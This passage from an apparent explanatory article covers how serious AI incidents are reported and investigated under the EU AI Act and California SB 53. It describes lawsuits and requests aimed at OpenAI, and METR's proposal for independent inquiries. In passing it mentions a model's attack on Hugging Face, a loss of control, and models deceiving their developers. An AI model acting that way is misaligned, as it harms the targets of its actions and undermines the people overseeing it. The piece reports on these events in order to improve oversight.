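The European Union's AI Act also requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office within 15 days, and the most severe within two, according to Fortune (2026). The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had reported the wiki case but would not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company met the deadline. If the period begins only when a developer learns of an incident, the law does little to discourage slow detection.

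California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but it counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. The attack on Hugging Face would therefore not qualify on that ground. Another provision covers models that deceive their developers in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but it excludes evaluations designed to provoke such behaviour. A developer could dispute whether that exclusion covers a hacking test.

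Officials who asked for information directly had limited success. Representative Pat Ryan said that OpenAI had refused to tell him and a colleague whether it knew of cases similar to the one involving Hugging Face. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, demanded documents on 30 September and, according to his complaint, received a 14-page letter about events already public. He sued on 16 November, seeking financial penalties and changes to OpenAI's practices. OpenAI says it has cooperated and will continue to do so. The lawsuit may force disclosure, but it also gives other companies a reason to keep fewer records.

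METR wants independent investigators to establish the root causes of serious incidents. As The Decoder explains, the investigators would ask which models and safeguards were involved, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would work. A full inquiry could take weeks or months, far longer than the six days METR and Redwood had in August.

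OpenAI has since agreed to partial outside scrutiny. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will examine its models, training and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement also helps OpenAI fulfil a voluntary accord signed at the White House in September. But Inc. Russia says that Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons. Under those terms, assessors could test whether a known safeguard works, but they would be less likely to find an incident in a run that nobody had thought to show them. Anthropic's fourth case had been in such a run since January.
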